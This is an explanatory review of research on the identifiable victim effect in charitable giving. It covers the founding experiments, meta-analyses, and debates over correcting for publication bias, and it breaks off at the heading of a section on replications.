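# The identifiable victim effect under test: meta-analyses and replications

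## What is the identifiable victim effect, and what did the first experiments show?

The identifiable victim effect is a greater willingness to help an identified victim than an unidentified or statistical one with the same need. An identified victim is singled out by details such as a name, an age, a photograph or a story. Statistical victims are described only by numbers, such as three million hungry children. Psychologists and economists have tested the effect since the 1990s, mostly by showing people slightly different appeals and comparing what they give. Researchers who later combined the published studies found a small average effect. In its atlas of replications, the open-science group FORRT records failed attempts to repeat experiments from two of the papers described below.

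### From Schelling to the first tests

The economist Thomas Schelling drew the contrast in a 1968 essay on what it is worth to prevent a death. If a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation to keep her alive until Christmas, Schelling wrote, many people will mail small change to help her. If Massachusetts hospitals will decay without a sales tax, causing slightly more deaths, hardly anyone will write a check. The usual real-life example is Jessica McClure, a toddler who was trapped in a Texas well for 58 hours in 1987. The public gave her family more than $700,000.

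Stories like these cannot show what people are responding to, because a child in a well differs from a line in a health budget in several ways. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) proposed four of these differences as possible causes. Identified victims are more vivid. They will certainly die without help, while statistical victims only might. The decision to help them comes after the accident rather than before it. They also make up the whole group at risk, since the girl in the well is the only person in danger.

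Jenni and Loewenstein wrote pairs of scenarios that differed on one of these points at a time and gave them to 127 students and shoppers. In the pair about proportions, a traffic program would save 25 lives a year, either all 25 of those lost at one highway interchange or 25 of the 50,000 lost nationwide. Of the 86 people who rated the scenarios separately, 44 rated the interchange program as more important and 13 the national one. Of the other 41, who compared the two directly, 21 favored the interchange program, 3 favored the national one, and the rest were indifferent. Vividness had no detectable effect. A second study, with 121 visitors to Pittsburgh airport, again gave the most support to an effect of the proportion saved, though the result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p < .06).

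Jenni and Loewenstein wondered whether the identifiable victim effect should be renamed the "percentage of reference group saved effect". That may have been going too far. Nobody in these studies gave any money, and the two researchers conceded that a program that saves 25 out of 25 people may simply sound more effective.

### A victim who has already been picked

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, doubted that proportion fully explained the effect. They also saw a problem with the obvious experiment, because donors who are told anything about a victim, even a first name, may be responding to that fact rather than to identification itself. So they told donors nothing about who the victim was and varied only whether the victim had already been determined.

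In their laboratory game, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each started with $10 in tokens. Half then drew a card that made them lose all their tokens. Each student who kept their tokens could share them with one who had lost, identified only by a number. Some drew the number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Those who drew it before deciding gave $3.42 on average, and those who drew it afterwards gave $2.12.

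The field experiment used a real charity, Habitat for Humanity, which builds homes for poor families. At Pittsburgh airport, in shopping centers and in other public places, 234 people earned $5 for filling in an unrelated survey and then received a letter describing four families on the charity's waiting list. In one version of the letter, the charity had already chosen which family would get the next house, and in the other it had yet to choose. No donor learned which family it was. When the charity had already chosen, people gave $2.93 on average and 69.5% gave something, compared with $2.33 and 56.9% when it had yet to choose.

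This test isolates identification almost completely, but it is unlike real fundraising, because charities don't seek donations by saying they have chosen a recipient they won't describe. The field result only just reached significance (p = .05). The researchers suspected that emotion caused the effect, but a follow-up survey of 42 students found no more sympathy for a family already chosen than for one not yet chosen.

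### One sick child or eight

Schelling's girl is identified by her age and brown hair, but she is also a single victim. Kogut and Ritov (2005) tested these two features separately in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*. In their Study 2, 112 students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem read about sick children who would die unless donors raised 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) for a new drug. Some students read about one child and others about eight, but the total cost was the same. Within each group, some students saw names, ages and pictures and the rest did not. This 2 × 2 design varied the two features independently, giving four versions of the appeal. The pictures of single children came from the group portrait, and each of the eight was shown to some students, so one appealing face could not account for the result.

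The gifts were hypothetical donations, meaning that students stated what they would give and paid nothing. The averages, in shekels, were:

| | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| Identified | 52.9 | 29.9 |
| Unidentified | 36.1 | 45.4 |

Identifying the victim raised the average donation by 16.8 shekels for a single child. For a group of eight, the average was 15.5 shekels lower with identification, but that drop was not statistically significant. The difference between the two effects, called an interaction, was significant (p < .009). Across both the single child and the group, identified victims received an average of about 41.4 shekels and unidentified ones about 40.8, so the data show practically no general effect of identification. The paper claimed only that identification works when there is one victim. Ratings of distress followed the same pattern as donations, but ratings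 of sympathy and compassion did not.

These averages are imprecise because each condition had only about 28 students and the pledges varied widely. Kogut and Ritov tested the logarithms of the pledges, a standard way to keep a few very large ones from dominating. In raw shekels, the 16.8 gap is only about a quarter of a standard deviation (the typical spread of the pledges), too small to distinguish from zero with so few people. Their earlier Study 1, with 247 students, found a difference in the same direction, but identification had a significant effect only when it included a picture.

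Study 3 in the same paper used real money to compare giving to one child with giving to eight, but every child was identified, so it could not test the effect of identification. A companion paper, *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (Kogut and Ritov, 2005), tested all four versions with real gifts from 153 students who had just earned 20 shekels. They gave an average of 10.71 shekels to the single identified child, 6.59 to the single unidentified child, 5.03 to the eight identified children and 8.17 to the eight unidentified children. This time, naming and picturing the group significantly reduced giving, which Kogut and Ritov had not expected.

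### Rokia and the famine statistics

The most famous experiment on the effect comes from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). The paper appeared online in 2006 and in print in 2007, and later papers cite the print year. People on and around a university campus in Pennsylvania earned five one-dollar bills for completing a survey about technology. They then received an envelope and a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. One version of the letter contained only famine statistics, such as the number of children short of food in Malawi (more than three million). Another had a photograph and short description of Rokia, a poor seven-year-old girl from Mali, and included a promise that any donation would go to her.

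The first of the paper's four studies, with 121 people, tested whether teaching people about the effect would change how much they gave. Half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics, with Jessica McClure as the example. Without the lesson, Rokia received $2.83 on average and the statistical victims $1.17. With it, Rokia received $1.36 and the statistical victims $1.26. The lesson nearly closed the gap, almost entirely by reducing donations to Rokia.

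Small and colleagues thought this suggested that deliberate thought reduces sympathy for one child without creating any for millions. They also recognized that participants who read that people give "more" to specific victims might have taken this to mean "too much" and adjusted their donations to please the researchers. Study 2 therefore gave everyone a lesson but varied its wording, telling some participants that people give "more" to specific people and others that they give "less" to statistics. The wording made no significant difference, which is somewhat reassuring, but 99 people is a small sample for concluding that there was no effect.

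Study 3 dropped the lesson. Its 159 participants read the statistics alone, Rokia's story alone, or Rokia's story together with the statistics, and gave $1.14, $2.38 and $1.43 respectively. Adding accurate information about the size of the famine thus took 95 cents off the average gift to Rokia. (Study 4 had people do arithmetic or report their feelings before they read the appeal. Those who had done arithmetic gave Rokia less, and the statistical victims about the same.)

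The evidence on emotion is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In Study 1, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. The supporting evidence was a closer link between feelings and donations among those who read about Rokia without the lesson.

### Different experiments, different questions

These papers may involve two separate effects, though summaries often cite them together as evidence for one. Cryder, Loewenstein and Scheines point out that identified victims usually appear as one person and statistical victims as a crowd, so the same gift solves a much larger share of the identified victim's problem. Rokia has a name and a face, but she is also only one girl, while the statistics describe millions of people. If Jenni and Loewenstein were right about proportions, people might favor her even if her name and face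 had no effect.

| Experiment | What differed between the versions | What a difference in gifts would show |
|---|---|---|
| Small and Loewenstein, both experiments | Whether the recipient had already been picked | That a determined victim gets more help, even when donors know nothing about the person |
| Kogut and Ritov, Study 2 | Identification and number, varied separately | Whether identification matters, and whether it matters as much for eight victims as for one |
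| Small and colleagues, Study 1 (without the lesson) and Study 3 (Rokia or statistics alone) | Identification and number, changed together | That one girl's story raises more than famine statistics, but not which feature is responsible |

The singularity effect is one of three ideas about the number of victims that are easy to confuse with the identifiable victim effect. It is a greater willingness to help one identified victim than a group of identified victims. In the companion paper by Kogut and Ritov, the single victim received 10.71 shekels and the group 5.03. The effect seems to depend on people seeing only one of the two appeals. When Kogut and Ritov made students choose between one identified child and a group of seven, the group received 5.29 shekels on average and the single child 2.29. The effect may also depend on culture. *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions* (Kogut, Slovic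 and Vastfjall, 2015) found it among western Israelis but not among Bedouin participants.

Compassion fade is a fall in sympathy or helping as the number of victims rises, whether from one to two or from a hundred to a thousand. Scope insensitivity means giving about the same amount however many victims there are. In the standard example, a survey found that people would pay only slightly more to save 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds than to save 2,000. A donor who gives $3 to every appeal is insensitive to scope but shows no identifiable victim effect, so evidence for one of these ideas does not establish another.

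### Putting the results on one scale

Dollars, shekels and importance ratings cannot go into one average as they stand, so researchers convert each result into an effect size. One common scale, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. In the Habitat for Humanity experiment the difference was $0.60 and the standard deviation about $2.28:

d = 0.60 / 2.28 ≈ 0.26

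The other scale, r, is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relationship. Here it relates which letter people received to how much they gave. With equal groups, r = d / √(d² + 4), which is about half of d for small effects. The Habitat result comes to r ≈ .13. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in gifts that the wording of the letter accounted for, which was less than 2%. The effect in the laboratory game was larger, at d ≈ 0.59 or r ≈ .28, and the gap between Rokia and the statistics in Study 1 was larger still, at roughly d = 0.9.

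A meta-analysis takes a weighted average of such figures, giving more weight to more precise studies, which are usually the larger ones. Averaging just the two experiments by Small and Loewenstein this way gives a d of about 0.34, which is closer to the field study's result because that study had three times as many people.

The two results could differ by chance alone. The laboratory game had only 76 participants, so its result is compatible with a true d from about 0.1 to 1.0, which includes the field result. Heterogeneity is variation beyond chance, which arises because the true effect is larger in some settings than in others. A random-effects meta-analysis allows for heterogeneity by assuming that the true effect differs between studies and estimating the average.

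This arithmetic doesn't correct for a biased selection of studies. Publication bias is the tendency for studies with significant or expected results to be published more often than others. Small samples make the problem worse. An experiment with 76 people in two equal groups reaches conventional significance only if it finds a d of about 0.46 or more. If the true effect were 0.2, every significant positive result from an experiment of that size would be at least double the true effect. If journals published only those results, a meta-analysis of the published studies would also overstate the effect, however many studies it included.

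## How large is the effect when the published studies are combined?

The average effect is very small. In *The identifiable victim effect*, Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 comparisons between identified and unidentified victims and found an average of r = .05, or about d = 0.10. An effect of that size would have meant an extra 23 cents per person in the Habitat for Humanity experiment, where the observed difference was 60 cents.

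### Which experiments qualified

Lee and Feeley searched six databases for work from 1968 to 2015, along with the reference lists of the papers they found. To qualify, an experiment had to show some people an identified victim and others anonymous or statistical victims. The victims had to be suffering from poverty, disease, disaster or some other serious harm. The experiment also had to measure how much money people gave, or how much money or time they said they would give. Thirteen of the 21 relevant papers met these criteria.

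Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis excludes two of the founding papers. Jenni and Loewenstein had mostly collected ratings of importance, not donations. Lee and Feeley excluded Small and Loewenstein's paper because its recipients were not victims, which is an odd reason given that they were poor families waiting for a house. The paper would probably not have qualified anyway, since donors learned nothing about the family. Its exclusion leaves the meta-analysis without the purest test of identification. The meta-analysis also contains no unpublished work, because the only two unpublished items in the search, both theses, did not qualify. Kogut is an author of six of the 13 included papers.

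Those papers reported 22 experiments, but the total reaches 41 because Lee and Feeley entered the separate arms of an experiment as separate results. Study 1 of *Sympathy and callousness*, for example, supplied two results by comparing Rokia with the statistics both without the lesson and after the lesson, which had nearly closed the gap. Other experiments included groups of victims, or victims who seemed to blame for their own illness. The average of .05 therefore mixes ordinary appeals with conditions researchers added to find out where the effect stops, so it isn't a reliable forecast for a charity's standard letter about one child.

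Another of Lee and Feeley's rules favored a larger estimate. When an experiment had several versions with an identified victim and one control, they used the version with the most detail. In Kogut and Ritov's Study 1, that was the version with a picture, the only one that had produced a significant effect.

### An average that barely clears zero

The 95% confidence interval around the average runs from .003 to .10, so the data are compatible with almost no effect and with one twice as large as the estimate.

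The individual results also varied more than chance would explain. If all 41 comparisons shared one true effect, Q, a standard measure of their scatter, should be about 40, but it was 104.65. The excess is 61.8% of the total, and this percentage, called I², estimates how much of the scatter reflects real differences between studies. By convention that is moderate heterogeneity, but it matters a great deal when the average effect is so small. If the true effects have a standard deviation of .10, a guess that fits the width of the confidence interval, then 95% of them would lie between about −.15 and .25, and identification would help in some settings and hurt in others.

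An effect of this size is also nearly invisible to a normal laboratory experiment. Statistical power is the chance that a study will get a significant result if the effect is real. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed per group for 80% power is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 to 80% power. With d = 0.10, the formula gives about 1,570 people per group. With 60 per group, the standard error of d is about 0.18, nearly twice the effect, and power is between 8% and 9%. With 28 per group, as in Kogut and Ritov's Study 2, power is about 7%, compared with a 5% chance of a significant result if there were no effect.

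A small experiment that finds no effect is very weak evidence against an effect of d = 0.10. But if the true effect were that small everywhere, small experiments should rarely have detected it, and it appears repeatedly in the founding papers. Either the effect is much larger in some settings, or favorable results were more likely to be published.

Lee and Feeley made only a limited check for such selection. They drew a funnel plot, a chart that sets each result against its standard error. Small studies scatter widely, and if those with disappointing results went unpublished, one side of the scatter is missing. Lee and Feeley saw no serious asymmetry and concluded there was little cause for concern. They reported no statistical test for asymmetry and made no correction.

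### How much one enormous study counts

The largest study in the collection had 12,802 participants and found r = .004. Whether it dominates the combined estimate depends on the method used to combine the studies. A small example can show this by combining that study with two invented ones, each with 120 participants and an r of .25.

| Method | Weight of the large study | Weight of each small study | Average r |
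|---|---|---|---|
| Weight by sample size | 98.2% | 0.9% | .009 |
| Random effects, between-study variance of .01 | 48% | 26% | .13 |

In a random-effects analysis, a study's weight is 1 divided by the sum of its own sampling variance and the variance of the true effects between studies. The sampling variance is about 1/(n − 3) on the scale used for averaging correlations, and the between-study variance is the same for every study. The sum is about .0001 + .01 for the large study and about .0085 + .01 for each small one. Because the between-study variance makes up most of both sums, a study with more than 100 times as many people gets less than twice the weight.

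Random-effects models give small studies a lot of influence because, if the true effect differs from place to place, a huge study measures one place very precisely but provides little information about the others. If the small studies were published because their results were striking, however, this method gives a lot of influence to the least trustworthy results. Lee and Feeley used random effects, and the three largest studies in their collection all found almost no effect.

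### When hardly anyone gives

The study of 12,802 people was very probably part of the charity mailing reported in *The identifiable victim effect in charitable giving* (Lesner and Rasmussen, 2014). That paper is among the 13, and its letters went to 25,797 previous donors, about twice as many people. The letter about one identifiable victim did not bring in significantly larger donations.

Mailings need care, because r is a poor guide to practical importance when few people respond. Imagine that a charity sends two letters to equal numbers of people, and that 2% of recipients give after one letter and 3% after the other. The better letter has brought in half as many donors again, which any fundraiser would celebrate. For two yes-or-no variables and equal groups, r is half the difference in rates divided by the standard deviation of giving:

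r = 0.005 / √(0.025 × 0.975) ≈ .03

Almost all recipients gave nothing whichever letter they got, so the letter can explain very little of the variation in their giving. In a laboratory study where about half the participants give, the same r of .03 would mean that the share who give rises from roughly 48% to 52%.

A real fundraising experiment described by the research network J-PAL produced similar numbers. An appeal to people's identity as members of their city drew gifts from 5.51% of recipients, compared with 4.12% for a statewide drive. If the groups were equal in size, that increase of a third would again correspond to r ≈ .03.

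This only partly defends the effect against the result of the largest study. With 12,802 people, the 95% interval around that study's r of .004 runs from about −.013 to .021. Assuming that 2.5% of recipients gave, that range would run from about 15% fewer donors to about 30% more. Lee and Feeley worked from the amounts people gave, counting non-donors as zero, so differences in the size of gifts add noise. A near-zero r from a mailing is therefore equally compatible with a letter worth using and one that does slight harm, and it is not evidence for the effect.

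### A photographed child in poverty

Because the results varied so much, Lee and Feeley tested 15 possible moderators, features that go with a larger or smaller effect. According to the abstract, the effect is reliable mainly with a single victim, or with a photographed child who is poor, bears little responsibility for the need and is "associated with monetary requests". The quoted phrase seems to refer to experiments in which people gave real money.

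| Feature | Average r with it | Average r without it | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One identified victim rather than a group | .10 | −.09 | p ≈ .001 |
| Comparison with one unidentified victim rather than a group | .13 | .01 | p = .053 |
| Photograph | .07 | .01 | p = .470 |
| Child victims | .07 | not significant | not significant |
| Poverty rather than disease or injury | .08 | not significant | not significant |
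| Victim not responsible for the need | .06 | not significant | not significant |
| Real gifts of money | .08 | not significant | not significant |

The number of identified victims was the only factor for which the two averages differed significantly from each other. The average for a single victim is .10, or about d = 0.20, based on 33 comparisons, with an interval from .03 to .16. The average for groups is based on just eight comparisons and has an interval from −.19 to .001, so naming and picturing a group may well reduce giving. Fifteen independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive more than half the time, but a p-value near .001 remains significant after correcting for that. An earlier experiment by Kogut and Ritov, which varied number and identification separately, also supports the difference.

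The evidence that a photograph increases the effect is much weaker. The average effect was .07 with a photograph and .01 without one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .470). Lee and Feeley highlighted that only the first average is significant, but that doesn't show that the two differ. The same objection applies to childhood, poverty, blame and real money. Whether victims and donors shared a nationality made no detectable difference either.

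Even a significant difference would be hard to interpret, because these features tend to occur together. Rokia is a single child, shown in a photograph, who is poor through no fault of her own and who received real money. Her results therefore go in the favorable column of every row in the table except the one about the comparison victim. Suppose 20 experiments used photographed children and found r = .10, and 20 others described adults without a photograph and found no effect. Sorting the experiments by age or by photograph would give the same two averages, .10 and zero, so we couldn't tell from those 40 experiments which feature was responsible.

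Another meta-analysis had the same problem. *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos*, which combined 55 results on people's tendency to think badly of innocent victims, found larger effects in older studies and in studies with more emotionally powerful material, but the older studies also tended to use the more powerful material. A regression can separate the effects of two such features only if enough studies have one without the other, and 22 experiments are few for 15 features. A new experiment that varies the photograph and the child's age independently would separate their effects better.

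None of the moderators makes the effect large. The highest averages Lee and Feeley found were r = .13, for field studies and for comparisons with one unidentified victim, and r = .12, for experiments in the United States. By comparison, the gap between Rokia and the famine statistics in Study 1 was about d = 0.9, or an r of about .41.

### One victim or many

Butts and colleagues (2019), in *Helping one or helping many?*, also combined 41 studies, though the matching number is a coincidence. Their studies were on compassion fade and included 95 independent samples and 13,259 people. On average, help fell as the number of victims rose (r = −.11).

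That result concerns the number of victims, whereas Lee and Feeley examined the effect of identifying a victim. A fundraiser could accept it and still doubt that naming a victim has any effect.

Butts and colleagues' findings about mechanism still bear on the identifiable victim effect. People who faced more victims expected less pleasure from giving (r = −.12) and thought their gift would achieve less (r = −.21). Empathic concern, meaning sympathy for the people in need, did not change significantly. These results fit Jenni and Loewenstein's suspicion about proportions better than they fit the idea that sympathy declines as the number of victims grows.

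### Advice to charities, and a test on machines

This distinction was lost when the research was turned into practical advice. Saeri, Slattery and colleagues (2022), in *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?*, reviewed 21 systematic reviews covering 1,339 studies. They found the most robust evidence for four strategies, one of which was emphasizing individual beneficiaries. Their figure for an "identifiable victim", r = .13, comes from Butts and colleagues, so it is mainly evidence about the number of victims. They do not cite the Lee and Feeley paper that reports an r of .05. The Lee and Feeley paper they do cite is about asking for odd sums such as 17 cents.

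Featuring one person instead of a crowd may still be good advice, but that doesn't mean a charity will raise more by adding a name and a face to an appeal that is already about one person. Saeri and colleagues also qualified their own recommendation. They judged the certainty of every effect in their review to be low, partly because many of the underlying reviews neglected publication bias and many experiments involved less than $10. They also noted that featuring a single beneficiary makes no difference to the likelihood of giving when the cause is obviously severe and widespread. Famine, the subject of the Rokia experiments, seems to be such a cause.

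In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) had 16 language models allocate a hypothetical $5 in versions of the classic experiments and found a pooled effect of d = 0.22. Raiyan describes this as about twice the human effect for single victims, but the comparison treats Lee and Feeley's r of .10 as a d of 0.10. An r of .10 converts to a d of about 0.20, so the human and model effects are practically the same. Because the experiments tested language models, they don't reduce the uncertainty about the effect in people.

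## Does the effect survive correction for publication bias?

The average effect across all the published experiments probably does not survive correction. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalyzed the studies in Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis with a method that corrects for publication bias. The average fell from r = .05 to r = .002, with a 95% interval from 0 to .004. They found moderate evidence of publication bias and strong evidence that the average effect is zero.

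The method is robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA), which Maier helped develop. Much of the apparent precision of its near-zero estimate, an r of .002 with a narrow interval, comes from the way RoBMA averages.

### Thirty-six models of the same studies

Any correction for publication bias depends on assumptions about unseen studies, and different assumptions can give very different results. RoBMA combines models with different assumptions and gives more weight to those that fit the data better. Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022) describe the standard version, which combines 36 models, in *Robust Bayesian meta-analysis*. Each model assumes the presence or absence of an average effect, of heterogeneity and of publication bias. For each of the three, presence and absence have equal prior probability.

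A model without an effect fixes the average at zero. A model with an effect lets the average take any value, but it needs a prior, which states how plausible each value is in advance. The default prior is a normal distribution centered on d = 0 with a standard deviation of 1. There are nine options for publication bias: none, six selection models and two regression models. That makes 2 × 2 × 9 = 36 models.

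Selection models estimate how likely results of each kind were to reach publication. They divide p-values at cutoffs such as .05 and estimate how often results on one side appeared compared with results on the other. If nonsignificant results had a quarter of the chance of significant ones, each published nonsignificant result would stand for four that researchers had obtained, and the model would lower the average accordingly. In symbols, the chance of seeing a published result y is proportional to:

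ω(p) × Normal(y; μ, se² + τ²)

Here ω(p) is the relative chance of publication for a result with p-value p, μ is the average effect, se is the study's standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects. In two of the six models, journals favor significant results in either direction. In the other four, journals favor results in the predicted direction, and two of those four also allow for the suppression of negative results.

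The regression models, called PET and PEESE, use the link between effect size and standard error. Selective publication tends to leave small published studies with larger effects than big ones. Both models fit that trend and extend it to a study with no sampling error at all:

PET: effect = μ + β × se

PEESE: effect = μ + β × se²

If studies with a standard error of 0.20 average d = 0.30 and those with a standard error of 0.10 average d = 0.20, PET estimates the true average at 0.10 and PEESE at about 0.17. PET is the right model when there is no effect, and PEESE is usually the better approximation when there is one.

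RoBMA then weights all 36 models by how well they predicted the data. It calculates each model's marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed results averaged over the parameter values the model's priors allow. It multiplies this by the model's old weight, then rescales the new weights so that they add up to 1. The final estimate is the weighted average of the 36 estimates.

Bartoš and colleagues demonstrate this on nine experiments in which the psychologist Daryl Bem seemed to show that people can sense the future. The answer depends heavily on which bias models are in the mix:

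| Bias models included | Bayes factor | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Two selection models, either direction | 97.89 for an effect | .149 |
| All six selection models | 1.91 for an effect | .097 |
| PET and PEESE only | 4.42 for no effect | .013 |
| All eight | 2.09 for no effect | .038 |

A Bayes factor measures how many times better one set of models predicted the data than another. By convention, 1 to 3 is weak evidence, 3 to 10 is moderate and anything above 10 is strong. The first version of RoBMA included only the two selection models in the top row, and it would have shown strong support for precognition.

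The full version of RoBMA has performed well against real data. Bartoš and colleagues compared 15 psychology meta-analyses with large preregistered replications of the same effects, which journals had agreed to publish whatever the results. Ordinary random-effects averages were about 2.6 times the replication results, while RoBMA's were 1.16 times. But RoBMA reached no strong conclusion in 12 of the 15 cases, and it never found strong evidence against an effect.

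### Turning the Bayes factor into a probability

For the identifiable victim effect, Maier and colleagues report a Bayes factor of BF01 = 14.93, meaning that the models with no effect predicted the data about 15 times better than the models with one. That isn't the probability that there is no effect, which also depends on what someone believed beforehand:

odds after the data = Bayes factor × odds before the data

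A reader who starts with even odds would end with odds of 14.93 to 1 in favor of "no effect", a probability of 14.93 / 15.93, or about 94%. A reader who had seen the founding experiments and thought an effect nine times as likely as none would end with odds of 14.93 / 9, or about 1.66 to 1, in favor of "no effect", a probability of about 62%. A reader would have to start with odds of about 15 to 1 in favor of the effect to end up undecided.

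The corrected probability of an identifiable victim effect, about 6%, is unusually low for a psychological effect. *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses* (Bartoš, Maier and colleagues, 2022) applied RoBMA to 605 meta-analyses in psychology, also with even starting odds. Correction reduced the median probability of an effect from 98.9% to 55.7%. The evidence of publication bias in the identifiable victim literature is less decisive. "Moderate" evidence conventionally means a Bayes factor between 3 and 10, which with even starting odds puts the probability of bias between 75% and 91%.

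The figure of 14.93 may be too high. Lee and Feeley's 41 comparisons came from only 22 experiments, and comparisons from the same experiment tend to resemble each other, so an analysis that treats them as independent counts some of the evidence more than once. Two years after the reanalysis appeared, Bartoš, Maier and Wagenmakers (2026) introduced a version of RoBMA that accounts for this dependence in *Robust Bayesian multilevel meta-analysis*. They tried it on 412 results about whether family-based treatment of a sick child also benefits parents and siblings. The standard version would have found strong evidence of no effect, but the new version gave a Bayes factor of about 1.08 for no effect, which is practically no evidence either way. The result for the identifiable victim data may not change as much, but those data are an obvious candidate for the same analysis.

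### An average made mostly of zeros

The estimate of .002 is a weighted average across models. With even starting odds, models that fix the effect at exactly zero hold about 94% of the final weight. If, hypothetically, all the other models agreed on r = .10, the average would still be only .006. The estimate therefore mostly reflects the Bayes factor and provides little information about how large the effect is if it exists.

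The interval has the same problem. A standard 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. If the probability of any effect is only about 6%, the 2.5% above the upper limit is about 40% of that. So although the interval runs from 0 to .004, an effect, if there is one, could still be larger than .004.

A rough calculation shows how far an estimate can fall without any correction for bias. Treat Lee and Feeley's result as a single estimate of d = 0.10 with a standard error of 0.05, and compare a model fixed at zero with one that uses RoBMA's default prior:

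BF01 = Normal(0.10; 0, 0.05²) / Normal(0.10; 0, 1 + 0.05²) ≈ 2.7

A result that is just significant by the usual test is weak evidence for no effect under the default prior. Averaging the two models from even odds gives d ≈ 0.027, or r ≈ .013, about a quarter of the original figure. Under the default prior, large effects are quite likely and only about 8% of the probability lies between −0.10 and 0.10, so a small effect counts against the model that assumes an effect. With a narrower prior with a standard deviation of 0.20, the same data favor an effect by about 1.6 to 1.

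The choice of prior doesn't always matter this much. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) presents a quick way to recompute the Bayes factor for many prior widths, and for precognition the Bayes factor stayed near or below 1 across those widths. But a small precognition effect isn't plausible, whereas a test with a wide prior might miss a small identifiable victim effect, and the disputed estimate is only d = 0.10.

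RoBMA's developers accounted for the pull toward zero in their survey of 605 psychology meta-analyses. They measured bias with conditional estimates, which leave out the models that assume no effect, because including those models would have exaggerated publication bias. A conditional estimate is also the better answer to a fundraiser who asks how big the effect would be if it were real.

### A test in which RoBMA got it wrong

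Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a September 2026 blog post, argues that RoBMA shrinks estimates twice, first through the prior, which pulls the conditional estimate toward zero, and again when it averages in the models that assume no effect.

The post supports this with a simulation in which the true effects averaged d = .20 with a standard deviation of .40, so many were large and some were negative. The simulation deleted every study with a negative observed result, roughly a third of them, and ran RoBMA on the rest. Over 100 runs, RoBMA's average estimate was .065. The conditional estimate was about .13, closer to the true average but still too low. RoBMA showed at least moderate evidence for the real effect in 6% of runs, and for the false hypothesis of no effect in 31%.

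A simple form of bias was enough to produce these errors. The true effects followed a normal distribution, as RoBMA assumes, and some of its selection models allow for the suppression of negative results. But positive results alone aren't enough to locate the center of the full distribution. A center of .20 and a center near zero can leave much the same published record if the number of missing studies differs. The selection models estimated the average at about .06, and the regression models at about .42. RoBMA gave the regression models almost no weight, even though the selection models were not very close to the truth either.

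RoBMA's developers don't appear to have replied to the post, but they had already conceded part of its argument. In their 2026 simulations, the multilevel version did worst under extreme publication bias, mostly when true effects varied as widely as in the post, and there it underestimated the effect. In their 2022 paper, they acknowledged that RoBMA also overcorrects when researchers have tried many analyses to get a significant result. They recommended comparing RoBMA with methods outside the ensemble and treating the conclusion as fragile if they disagree.

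### Does the criticism apply to identifiable victims?

The simulation only partly matches Lee and Feeley's data. It removed every negative result, whereas their collection includes negative results for groups of victims and three large studies that found almost nothing. The largest of these had a standard error of about 0.02 on the d scale, compared with 0.05 for the most precise study possible in the simulation. Precise studies had therefore already measured the part of the distribution around zero, so RoBMA didn't have to fill it in without data. The true effects in the simulation also varied about twice as much as one would reasonably guess they do in Lee and Feeley's data.

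These differences make the simulation's 31% a poor estimate of the chance that Maier and colleagues' conclusion is wrong. But the models that assume no effect still pull the estimate toward zero, and they do so in the same way whatever the missing studies look like.

The large studies may also not be measuring the same thing as the small ones. The largest was probably a mailing, while many of the small experiments put an appeal directly in front of someone who had just been paid. If identification works better in the second situation, small studies will show larger effects even if every study was published. PET and PEESE would adjust for that pattern as if it were publication bias.

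Román-Caballero and Vadillo (2024), in *A meta-analyst should make informed decisions*, show that this kind of mistake can happen. They simulated literatures without publication bias in which some researchers sensibly used larger samples to look for smaller effects. RoBMA found bias anyway and underestimated the average effect. Another version of the paper reports that RoBMA also systematically detected bias in real data from replication projects, which had published every result. Power calculations were not the reason the charity mailings ran to thousands of letters, so the cause here would be different, but the data would show the same pattern of larger samples with smaller effects.

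Comparing small and large studies within the same setting would help distinguish publication bias from a real difference between settings. But the published literature has few large laboratory experiments and few small mailings, so setting and sample size are hard to separate.

### What a zero average leaves open

The reanalysis removes most of the support for the claim that the effect holds generally. Fairly modest publication bias would be enough to account for an average as small as Lee and Feeley's. Even a reader who thinks RoBMA overcorrects has little reason to believe the true average is larger than r = .05.

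Identification could still affect giving in particular settings even if its average effect is zero. If it raised giving by r = .10 in half of all appeals and lowered it by the same amount in the other half, the average would be zero, but a charity that knew which half its appeal was in could use the effect. In the family-treatment data, the corrected average was d = 0.05, but the 95% range for the true effect in a new setting ran from about −0.75 to 0.85.

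Replication Index's *Why Most Meta-Analyses (in Psychology) Could Be False* (2026) argues that it is usually implausible for true effects to be normally distributed around zero. Half of them would then run against the theory, which would predict an effect's direction no better than chance. Such a distribution is more plausible than usual for identifiable victims, since identifying a whole group may well reduce giving.

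The most promising exception is the case of a single victim, where Lee and Feeley found an average effect of r = .10. That figure is not corrected for publication bias, and it comes from the comparisons in which researchers most expected an effect, where null results were probably hardest to publish. More modeling of the same published studies is unlikely to show how much of the .10 is real. *External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence* (2026) found that, under some kinds of selective publication, a method using evidence from outside the published record did substantially better than RoBMA-style averaging. For a single identified victim, the best evidence of that kind would come from large experiments in which researchers committed to reporting the result before they knew it.

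## What happened when the experiments were repeated, and when real money was at stake?

Researchers have repeated two of the classic experiments, using analysis plans they registered in advance, and found no identifiable victim effect in either. Other teams running similar experiments have also mostly found no effect on giving. There is less evidence from real donations, but it doesn't support a general effect.

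### Rokia again, without the cash

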